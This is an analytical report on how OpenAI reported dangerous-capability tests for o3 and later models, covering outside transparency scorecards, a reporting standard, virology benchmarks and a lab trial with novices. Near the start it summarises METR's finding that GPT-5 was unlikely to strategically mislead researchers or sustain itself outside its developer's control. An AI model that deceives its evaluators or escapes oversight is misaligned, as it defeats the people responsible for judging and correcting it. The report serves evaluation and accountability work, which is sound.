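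The most useful addition came from METR, an outside evaluator, which concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them strategically about its abilities, or to sustain itself outside its developer's control. METR said these conclusions held "with some margin" and would probably still hold after a further improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. It relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that the company knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance. The o3 card included no such margin or assurance, though METR's threshold of a tenfold speed-up is far higher than OpenAI's definition of High for self-improvement.

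For its own verdict in that category, OpenAI reported only that GPT-5 "did not meet our High thresholds", without stating what those thresholds were. But it added a test that GPT-5 plainly failed, which asked models to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major project and taken a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. The best score was 2%, so "poor" is much easier to accept as a description here than it was for o3's 44% on pull requests.

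### What prompted the changes

OpenAI presents the changes to its cybersecurity tests as refinements. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, it recounts replacing some hacking challenges to reflect "the evolving cybersecurity landscape", removing trivial ones, and enlarging the set of simulated networks with successive releases. It does not mention outside criticism in that account. The new scheme may still owe something to the critics, but OpenAI also needed it because it expected to reach High soon and had to decide what would count as reaching it.

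Outside influence is easier to trace in biology, though the outsiders were reviewers OpenAI had invited. OpenAI changed the virology test on SecureBio's recommendation. It also said it had added an uncontaminated protocol test in response to the gpt-oss reviewers, and TroubleshootingBench matches that description.

When OpenAI released o3, its commitment to publish its reasoning was voluntary. The law has since become another source of pressure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and OpenAI says it designed the document to meet the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

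## How outside scorecards rated the release

Of the outside scorecards that covered o3, Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index came closest to rating the release itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people adapt to many uses. For OpenAI, that model was o3. The results came out in December 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.

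### The Stanford score

The index measures disclosure, not safety. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT wrote its 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover the resources that go into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including tests of its capabilities and risks. The last 36 cover what happens after release, including usage rules and incident reporting.

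The researchers asked each company to submit a report on its own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six companies, among them Anthropic. OpenAI did submit a report. Readers can see its answers in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, together with the score on each indicator and a short reason. (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

OpenAI scored 35 points, against an average of 40.69 for the 13 companies. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. OpenAI's score was 14 points lower than in 2024. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, it fell from second place in 2023 to fifth in 2025. Part of the fall may be because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025, but they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

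The total has little to do with the dispute over o3. OpenAI earned one of the 34 points for resources, 13 of the 30 for the model, and 21 of the 36 for what happens after release. About half of the points it missed therefore concern training data, computing power and similar matters, which Stein-Perlman's critique was not about. Many of its points were for company policies that would have earned the same credit with any OpenAI model, such as usage rules, payments for reporting security flaws, and whistleblower protections. The indicators in the table are more relevant to the system card.

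| Indicator | Points | The graders' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of capabilities | 1 | OpenAI reports results on several kinds of capability test |
| Evaluation of risks | 1 | OpenAI gives quantitative results for the risks it lists |
| Risk thresholds | 1 | OpenAI discloses the harms, how it scores them, and what would block, delay or change a release |
| Effect of safeguards | 1 | OpenAI compares helpful-only models with versions that have safeguards |
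| Reproducibility of capability tests | 0 | The published code does not cover every test |
| Reproducibility of risk tests | 0 | The published code seems to leave out some tests, such as Cyber Range |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | No information |
| Outside testing before release | 0 | OpenAI gives neither the terms of the testing nor any payments |

OpenAI lost the points for reproducibility although it had published some of its tests. It pointed the graders to two public collections of code and test questions, but they replied that these did not cover everything it had reported. The rule is strict because a company must make all its results reproducible to get the point. OpenAI also had good reason to keep some questions private, such as those on tacit knowledge.

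OpenAI also gave no figures on how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Wan and colleagues found no company that disclosed this adequately. Leaving the figures out may have weakened OpenAI's own argument, since evidence that o3 had already seen some of the ProtocolQA answers would make the "not High" conclusion easier to believe.

OpenAI's failure to disclose the terms of outside testing matters more. It named the organizations that had early access, but the graders also wanted to know when each could release its results, how far OpenAI controlled them, and whether either side paid the other. If OpenAI had published the terms, readers would know whether the US and UK government institutes, whose findings are missing from the o3 card, could report them freely or needed the company's permission.

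The graders were not always consistent. They gave OpenAI a point for disclosing which parties it had contracted to evaluate risks, citing the two government institutes. They gave it no point for disclosing who had special access to the model, because it was unclear whether the list was complete, although the first indicator also calls for figures on all the parties involved. One point hardly changes a total of 35, but the inconsistency is a reason not to rely heavily on any single mark.

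### Did OpenAI disclose its thresholds?

Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI full credit for disclosing its risk thresholds, which seems to directly contradict Stein-Perlman's complaint that the company had not said which results would have indicated danger.

To earn that point, a company must explain "which harmful outcomes are being scored", "how the scores are computed (in general terms, not necessarily disclosing internal algorithms)", and what would lead it to block, delay or change a release. The graders decided that OpenAI had explained all three, and found the third explanation in the Preparedness Framework.

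The rule does not require a number or the name of a test. The researchers' sample answer describes an invented company whose threshold for biological risk is "the ability to autonomously create bioweapons". This company rates its current models as medium and would delay any model that went higher. OpenAI earned its point under the rule as written, because its definition of High in biology is at least as precise as the sample answer. It specifies the kind of user, the kind of threat, and the tools to compare the model against.

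Readers can learn what OpenAI is worried about from a phrase such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Stein-Perlman instead wanted to know what score on ProtocolQA or the tacit-knowledge test would have persuaded OpenAI that a model could give such assistance. OpenAI published the definition but not those scores, so he and the Stanford graders can both be right. In its answer to the graders, OpenAI quoted its clause on holistic judgement, which amounts to saying that no test score settles the matter.

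The graders were still generous in accepting that OpenAI had disclosed how it computes its scores. OpenAI describes how it scores each test, but not how it turns a set of scores into a verdict of High or not High, which is the step in dispute. The evidence listed for the indicator also includes a remark that OpenAI has disclosed "quantitative risk thresholds", but the quotation from the o3 card that precedes it only names the three Tracked Categories.

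A company can also earn the point by disclosing that it uses no explicit thresholds. That makes sense in an index of transparency, but it means that a company with the point may not have a threshold anyone could apply.

OpenAI could have met both of Stein-Perlman's main requests and still scored 35 in the index. Printing an indicative threshold beside every score in the o3 card would have gained it nothing, because it already had full credit on that point. None of the 100 indicators deals with elicitation as such, and details of prompts and scaffolds would have raised OpenAI's score only if they let outsiders reproduce all the tests.

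Wan and colleagues do share part of his concern. They write that companies evaluate their flagship models extensively, but that these evaluations are of limited value to outsiders. They say companies reveal too little about their methods, leave out what others would need to repeat the work, and only sometimes let third parties test a model before release. This finding covers the whole industry, and OpenAI's marks on reproducibility and outside testing fit it well.

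### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades whole companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this edition on 17 July 2025. Between 24 March and 24 June, it gathered evidence on 33 indicators from public documents, such as system cards, and from a survey of the companies. Six experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded seven companies in six domains. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

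The table gives the grades for the three companies with the highest overall scores.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C (2.10) | C+ (2.64) | C- (1.76) |
| Risk assessment | C | C+ | C- |
| Information sharing | B | A- | B |
| Safety frameworks | C | C | D+ |
| Current harms | B | B- | C+ |
| Governance and accountability | C- | A- | D |
| Existential safety | F | D | D- |

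A C is worth 2.0 on the American scale that the institute uses, so OpenAI's overall grade is mediocre in absolute terms, though only Anthropic did better. The grade is also a poor guide to the release, because the panel considered OpenAI's corporate structure, its lobbying, and its plans for controlling the human-level AI it hopes to build, and gave it an F for those plans.

The B for information sharing is little evidence against the critics, because it has little to do with reports on dangerous-capability tests. The panel covered those tests under risk assessment, where OpenAI got a C. For information sharing, it considered whether companies publish their system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) and their descriptions of how a model should behave. It also looked at voluntary reporting schemes, answers to the institute's own survey, the reporting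 of serious incidents, and openness about extreme risks.

The risk assessment domain covers the tests themselves, the elicitation behind them, controlled trials of uplift, independent review of a company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and payments to people who find flaws in a model. Anthropic scored highest, and the institute noted that Anthropic had run the only trials of biological risk with human participants. The institute credited OpenAI with testing models before adding safeguards and with sharing more than other companies about external evaluations. The Stanford graders gave OpenAI no point for its account of outside testing because they judged it against a fixed list of requirements, not against other companies.

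The Future of Life Institute cited the o3 card directly on elicitation. It recorded that OpenAI had tested a helpful-only model and had reported no fine-tuning for a particular domain or task. This supports the complaint that OpenAI either did not train o3 for the dangerous tasks or did not disclose that it had. Anthropic's entry is the same on both points. The institute found no mention of either practice for Google DeepMind and Meta, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had reported no tests. OpenAI was thus one of the two most informative of the seven companies on elicitation, but it reported none of the kind of training that Adler had called for.

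The institute also noted a detail that is missing from the running text of the card. OpenAI reported its multiple-choice biology results as "consensus@32", which means that the model answered each question 32 times and OpenAI marked the answer it gave most often. This usually brings out more ability than a single try. Suppose a model wavers between two answers and picks the right one 60% of the time. If its tries are independent, its most common answer out of 32 will be right about 87% of the time. (On questions where the model leans towards the wrong answer, voting lowers its score.)

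A novice could use the same method, because taking the most common answer does not require knowing which one is right. o3's scores on virology and tacit knowledge already reflect 32 tries, so the criticism that companies gave their models too few attempts does not apply to them. These scores are less likely to understate o3's ability than scores from single attempts.

One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers agreed with Stein-Perlman on the central question. The institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale harm. The reviewer wrote that even these companies usually don't explain explicitly how a test relates to the risk, or state the limitations of that reasoning. The reviewer therefore had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time", and the companies' small investment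 in outside evaluation lowered that confidence further.

This gives limited support to the criticism of o3, because the reviewer was describing three companies, wrote "usually", and did not single out the o3 card. When the institute suggested improvements for each company, it asked Anthropic, not OpenAI, to put such reasoning in its model cards. It suggested that OpenAI rebuild its safety team and protect the nonprofit elements of its governance. But these were only examples of what each company could do with modest effort, so the institute may have thought OpenAI's reasoning needed work too.

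The institute drew on an analysis by SaferAI, a nonprofit research organisation, for its grades on safety frameworks. One of the four indicators in this domain is close to Stein-Perlman's complaint: whether a company turns its general tolerance for risk into "concrete, measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses". OpenAI got a C for the domain, which equalled the best grade. The grade is for the company's published policy and doesn't measure how OpenAI applied that policy to o3 or how well it reported what it did.

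Stein-Perlman's scorecard on AI Lab Watch also rates whole companies, and because the ratings are his own, they aren't an independent check on his criticism of the o3 card. The Stanford and Future of Life indexes do provide an independent check, but only in the editions from when o3 was OpenAI's flagship model. Both indexes follow companies' current flagships, so later editions rate o3's successors.

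### A standard for reporting biological tests

Neither index has an indicator for whether a company explained which results would have changed its verdict. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) includes this among its 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is intended both as a guide for developers and as a marking scheme for outsiders.

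Several people from the dispute over OpenAI's reports contributed to the standard. Righetti was a co-author, and the group drew heavily on a checklist he had developed in 2024. Four other co-authors worked at METR or SecureBio. Stein-Perlman and Adler gave feedback, and the group also consulted people at leading AI companies. Rishi Bommasani, a main author on the Stanford index, was also a co-author. OpenAI received credit in that index for disclosing its thresholds, but the standard also calls for the test scores OpenAI left out.

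McCaslin and colleagues did not publish a grade for the o3 card. Five people tested a draft of the standard on two recent, unnamed reports, and the only graded report in the paper is a stylised example. The group mentions the o3 card in passing, saying that changes such as OpenAI's rewriting of ProtocolQA can improve a test, but that outsiders can follow those changes only if the developer documents them well. It also cites OpenAI as a developer that already tells readers how long it expects a model to stay below a threshold.

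Under the marking scheme, a report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Graders mark each test separately, except on the criteria about interpretation, which they can apply once to the whole report. They count only what appears in the report, so OpenAI could not earn credit for a human baseline it had explained only in an earlier card. The Stanford graders, by contrast, accepted evidence from policies, blog posts and help pages.

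The table applies six of the criteria to o3's biology section. It is an unofficial reading.

| Subject | For half a point | For a full point | What OpenAI reported for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a score can show | Whether a score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges, a reason for them, and whether the developer set them before the test | One test was nearly saturated; no score ranges |
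| Elicitation | The prompting, sampling, tools and scaffolds for each test | Prompt design, limits on time or tokens, and sampling settings | A general list of methods, and browsing for some results |
| Human baseline in virology | The number of people and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them | An average score |
| Overall conclusion | The verdict and its effect on the developer's decisions | How much each test contributed | The verdict and its effect |
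| What would have changed the conclusion | The results or other evidence that would have done so | Whether the developer had recorded this in advance | Nothing |
| The near future | How better elicitation might raise performance, and what that would mean for the risk | A reason, and a rough idea of when a model will reach the next threshold | Better elicitation could reveal more ability; models would reach High "in the near future" |

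On this reading, OpenAI would score reasonably well on its forecast and get half a point for its conclusion. It would get no points for explaining what would have changed that conclusion, and probably none for explaining what a score can show. Those last two criteria closely match Stein-Perlman's complaint.

Other criteria apply to the work of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Under these, developers should state how long the people who interpret the results had to consider them before release, and whether they disagreed about anything important. A sample answer describes three members of an imaginary safety team who dissented, and how the company dealt with their objections. OpenAI published the advisory group's verdict on o3 but not the discussion behind it.

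### A rule that leaves room for judgement

McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample answer that shows how a developer could weigh all its evidence together, as OpenAI says it does, and still commit itself in advance. Their imaginary company would raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions held:

- The model scores above the average human expert on two or more chemical or biological benchmarks.
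- It improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Attackers hired to test the safeguards get past them at least 40% of the time.
- Internal testers judge that it greatly increases the threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel think that it needs stronger safeguards for a safe release.

No single test decides the outcome under such a rule, and outsiders can still see when the developer has broken it. o3's scores on virology and tacit knowledge would probably have met the first condition, but OpenAI reported no uplift study that outsiders could use to check the second. Anyone who wanted to dispute the verdict would know which evidence to look for.

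The five conditions are only an illustration, and a specialist might choose others, but a developer can write such conditions down in advance. McCaslin and colleagues would give full credit to a developer that, in advance, published its conditions or shared them with a credible third party. They would also let the developer change its interpretation if new factors emerged, provided that it acknowledged the change. OpenAI would have kept its discretion and had to explain itself only when it departed from its plan.

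To avoid spreading dangerous information, the group also lets a developer leave a sensitive detail out of its public report without losing marks, provided it shares the detail with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. OpenAI could have given the US and UK institutes its indicative thresholds and asked them to confirm in the card that o3's scores stayed below them. Readers would then have had outside confirmation of the comparison without learning the thresholds.

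Graders use STREAM to mark how well a developer reports its tests, so a full score would not show that a model was safe. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report could meet every criterion even if the tests behind it were badly flawed. A poor score shows that outsiders lack the information to judge a model's safety, not that the model was dangerous.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks on all 28 criteria. The o3 card would fail on the question of what would have changed the conclusion, whatever its other marks. The standard did not exist when OpenAI published the card, and many other developers' reports would presumably fail it too. But doing better seems to require little effort. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers, they found that a developer could meet many of the criteria in a few sentences,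 which supports Stein-Perlman's view that explaining the results should be easy.

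## Whether o3 was in fact below High in biology

OpenAI may have been right that o3 was below High in biology, even though it did not justify this verdict in public. Whether it was right depends on whether o3 gave novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological threat, which nobody had measured when OpenAI released the model. Much of the relevant evidence appeared later, so it could not have justified the decision in April 2025, but it can help show whether the decision was correct.

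### The Virology Capabilities Test

Critics most often cite o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the month o3 was released. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, its staff recruited virologists by email and at a scientific conference, and 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* puts the number of virologists at 57. After review, editing and trials with non-experts, 322 questions remained, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. The questions test the practical, often unwritten knowledge needed to work out why an experiment failed. They leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which is about a later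 model that took the test.

o3's score of 43.8% was nearly double the experts' average of 22.1%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a more direct comparison. When o3 and each expert were matched on the questions in that expert's speciality, o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. This is fairer than comparing two averages, because an expert who happened to get hard questions is compared with o3 on the same hard questions. Each comparison is also noisier, since it rests on only part of the test.

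The 22.1% can't be compared with the human average of 40% in the o3 card. Each question in the older version of the test, which OpenAI used there, had one correct choice, whereas a multiple-choice VCT question can have several. With five options, a blind guess succeeds 20% of the time when exactly one is right, but only about 3% of the time when any combination could be right (1/31 ≈ 0.03). The lower human score therefore doesn't mean that SecureBio's virologists were less skilled.

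o3's lead on the VCT looks solid. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests and found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the VCT's text-only questions, so its advantage did not depend on the images.

It is less clear whether o3's lead over expert virologists means it had reached High. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, reported that GPT-4o already matched the median virologist on the VCT, and OpenAI had rated that model's biological risk as low. Either OpenAI was wrong about GPT-4o as well, or a model can match a typical virologist on this test without giving novices much help. Beating 94% of experts is a far stronger result than matching the median, so GPT-4o's low rating isn't enough reason to dismiss o3's result. But there is no agreed VCT score at which a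 model counts as dangerous, just as there was none for OpenAI's own tests.

### ChatGPT agent and the July decision

On 17 July 2025, three months after o3, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family that can research a topic across many websites, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company would treat the agent as High in biology and chemistry and turn on the corresponding safeguards. Stein-Perlman noted within days that the agent performed similarly to o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. He agreed that the agent might be dangerous, and thought OpenAI had not ruled this out for o3 either.

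The four biology tests that appear in both cards bear him out.

| Test | o3, April card | ChatGPT agent, July card |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Helpful-only version above 20% in every stage | Above 20% in every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the human average of 40% | Above 40%, but no higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 43% at best, against 42% for the median expert | Highest of the models tested, but below 42% |
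| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% |

The agent led only on ProtocolQA, where it still scored below the 43% that OpenAI had published for o3 in April. OpenAI explained that o3's score had since fallen because of "further decontamination efforts" against answers found online. The lower score supports the verdict on o3, because the single ProtocolQA result that had reached an expert baseline no longer did.

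OpenAI disclosed less favourable details about its baselines in August. In its paper on the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, OpenAI put the approximate expert baseline on the long-form questions at 20%. The o3 card gave no human score for that test, but its phrase "above 20%" now seems to mean that o3 beat the experts in every stage. In the same paper, OpenAI described the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA as the score of the 80th-percentile expert, though the o3 card calls it a consensus. One label may be a mistake. If the August label is right, o3 beat the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge but fell well short of that expert on ProtocolQA.

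On OpenAI's own evidence, o3 did at least as well as the human comparison group on three tests and worse than the median scientist on the fourth, ProtocolQA. Someone who expects a novice's project to fail at the troubleshooting stage could reasonably give ProtocolQA the most weight. The VCT also tests troubleshooting, though, and o3 beat nearly every expert on it. The VCT draws on problems that virologists had met in their own work, while the errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, but that doesn't settle which test better indicates what a novice could do with o3's help.

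#### Why OpenAI treated the agent differently

OpenAI wrote that it was acting as a precaution, and did not claim that the agent had crossed the threshold. It said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Its previous models had been "on the cusp" of High, and the agent was an incremental improvement on them. OpenAI argued that recent gains might each look minor but could together push a model past the threshold.

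That is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, but it makes where the threshold falls somewhat arbitrary. If the steps between models are small and nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, it could as easily have fallen one release earlier.

There was some evidence of a real difference between the two models, most of it from SecureBio, which had no findings in the o3 card. Eight SecureBio staff tried a helpful-only version of the agent and judged it better than o3 on tasks that benefit from gathering and analysing many sources, and roughly equal on other tasks. They thought the ability to work with many sources would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

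The individual results are mixed:

- On the VCT, SecureBio chose 15 questions that o3 usually failed and 10 that it always answered correctly. The agent did the same as o3, failing the hard questions and answering the easy ones.
- On two unpublished tests of work with human pathogens and of molecular biology, the agent scored below o3 on the questions selected. But it had begun answering after a single short burst of reasoning, apparently because of a change to the product, so these scores probably understate it.
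- On World-Class Biology, a test of rare expertise, SecureBio picked ten questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 typically got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.
- On a simulated attempt to acquire a pathogen by evading a control, the agent succeeded only in part, but it avoided an error that had commonly stopped earlier models.

The World-Class Biology result is the clearest sign of progress, but it rests on only ten questions. A model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get four or more right about one time in 20. SecureBio had also chosen questions on which o3 did badly, which gave the agent more room to improve on o3's score.

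OpenAI separately asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. They saw substantial potential for it to help users, especially graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. An inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology, would still need practical skills and critical judgement. The experts also noticed errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. They were most worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

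That undergraduate closely resembles the person in OpenAI's definition of High, who has "a basic relevant technical background". So even for a model treated as High, the experts OpenAI consulted did not clearly describe the kind of help the definition requires.

The July decision can't show that o3 was High, because OpenAI never established that the agent was. It does suggest that OpenAI might have treated o3 the same way if it had applied the same burden of proof in April. The best reason to think otherwise is that the agent was better at research than o3, a difference that SecureBio observed but that barely showed up in OpenAI's own four tests.

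### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The experiment closest to OpenAI's definition took place that summer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people to do laboratory work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Righetti, who had questioned OpenAI's evidence on o1-preview in 2024, was a senior author. OpenAI employees were among the many outsiders who helped with the study's design. The funders, which included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had no authority over the design.

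No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and most were undergraduates. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol or technical help. Participants also had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

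The tasks were harmless stand-ins for reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core sequence was keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling two specified pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The two supporting tasks were handling small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring a quantity of RNA.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group reached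 the step.

#### Was o3 among the models?

o3 was available from the first day. Participants could also use o4-mini, GPT-4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4 series, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and they gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out in August. The developers' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous exchanges, were off. OpenAI's models together produced 41.7% of the text that participants generated, measured in tokens, but Hong and colleagues report no result for o3 alone.

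The trial is therefore evidence about a group of models that included o3. Since participants could switch to whichever model they found most useful, a large benefit from o3 should have raised the overall results, unless few people used it or few used it well.

#### What the interval leaves open

Too few people finished the core sequence for the main comparison to be informative. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes a reduction of about a quarter. They put the probability that the models helped at all at about 86%.

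For the core sequence, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices can complete the sequence with the internet alone, that interval implies that between about 5% and 16% could complete it with language models (0.066 × 0.69 ≈ 0.046; 0.066 × 2.35 ≈ 0.155).

Whether such an increase would be "meaningful" depends on a threshold that OpenAI never gave. The trial is good evidence against High if the models must make novices five times as successful, but it leaves the question open if a doubling is enough. The researchers calculated afterwards that, with completion rates as low as those observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence.

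#### How close the trial comes to the definition

In some respects the trial fits OpenAI's definition of High well. It compared novices who had language models with novices who had ordinary online resources, which are close to the definition's baseline of 2021 tools. It also measured what people could do in a laboratory, which tests made up of questions cannot measure.

It fits less well in other ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also set the tasks separately, so nobody had to plan a whole project or carry the output of one stage into the next. These differences made the work easier than what an attacker would face, and it is hard to say whether a model would help more or less with the missing parts.

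The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of failing cells is an obvious thing to upload. But heavier users did no better at cell culture, so more prompting alone would probably not have changed the outcome. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

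An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. OpenAI's definition leaves open whether a model counts as High if it enables only one unusually capable novice in a thousand. If that is enough, the trial was far too small to detect the effect.

#### High scores that did not carry over

The trial's most useful result for the dispute over o3 may be the gap it found between models' scores on written tests and their usefulness in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA, the VCT and a test of DNA-cloning problems. Justen had found that several models matched or exceeded experts on that cloning test. Yet participants struggled most to get useful answers about cloning, because the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but they were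 no quicker to request the correct ones.

Specialists write the questions in such tests and know which details matter, whereas a novice may leave out a crucial detail or fail to notice a wrong answer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. These points considerably weaken the case, based on o3's virology score, that the model would be dangerous in a novice's hands.

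The trial also complicates OpenAI's argument about o1-preview and o1, that novices lack hands-on skills which a model cannot replace. Cell culture depends heavily on such skills, but more than half of the people without a model managed it, far more than the researchers had expected. Models also seemed to help most on this task. In cloning, part of the obstacle was the models' own mistakes, which better models could avoid. OpenAI may therefore have been right that o3 was below High, but for a reason that would not hold for long as models improved.

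On the overall evidence, o3 was more likely than not below High if High means a large benefit for typical novices. The evidence supports a much weaker conclusion if a twofold benefit is enough, or if the threshold concerns the most capable novices.

### o3 as the reference point for gpt-oss

OpenAI relied on its verdict about o3 again in August 2025, when it decided to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In the paper on worst-case risks, OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss it had specially trained for biology and hacking with o3, which it described as "below Preparedness High capability level" in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that the results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

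The specially trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than the helpful-only o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the rest of OpenAI's own biology tests. The two models averaged about the same on four other tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio.

Even after hostile training, gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, so if o3 was below High, gpt-oss was too. The comparison therefore supports the release only if OpenAI was right to determine in April that o3 was below High, and it had made that determination without publishing a threshold. If o3 had been High, a model that nearly equalled it might have been High too, and the comparison would have been a reason for alarm.

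OpenAI had grounds for the release besides the comparison with o3. The trained model fell short of human experts at debugging protocols, which is direct evidence that doesn't depend on o3. On most of the biology tests, another openly available model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so publishing gpt-oss would add little to what an attacker could already download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that even the specially trained version did not reach High.

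o3 was still an awkward choice of reference model. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High three weeks earlier, and cited this in the paper as a reason testing gpt-oss in biology was especially important. The agent had scored much like o3 on OpenAI's biology tests, and the trained gpt-oss came close to o3. Comparing gpt-oss with the agent would have placed it just below a model that OpenAI treated as High, and the same scores would have looked much less reassuring.

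A mistake would also have had worse consequences the second time, because OpenAI cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. OpenAI ran o3 on its own servers, where it could monitor conversations, add safeguards or withdraw the model.
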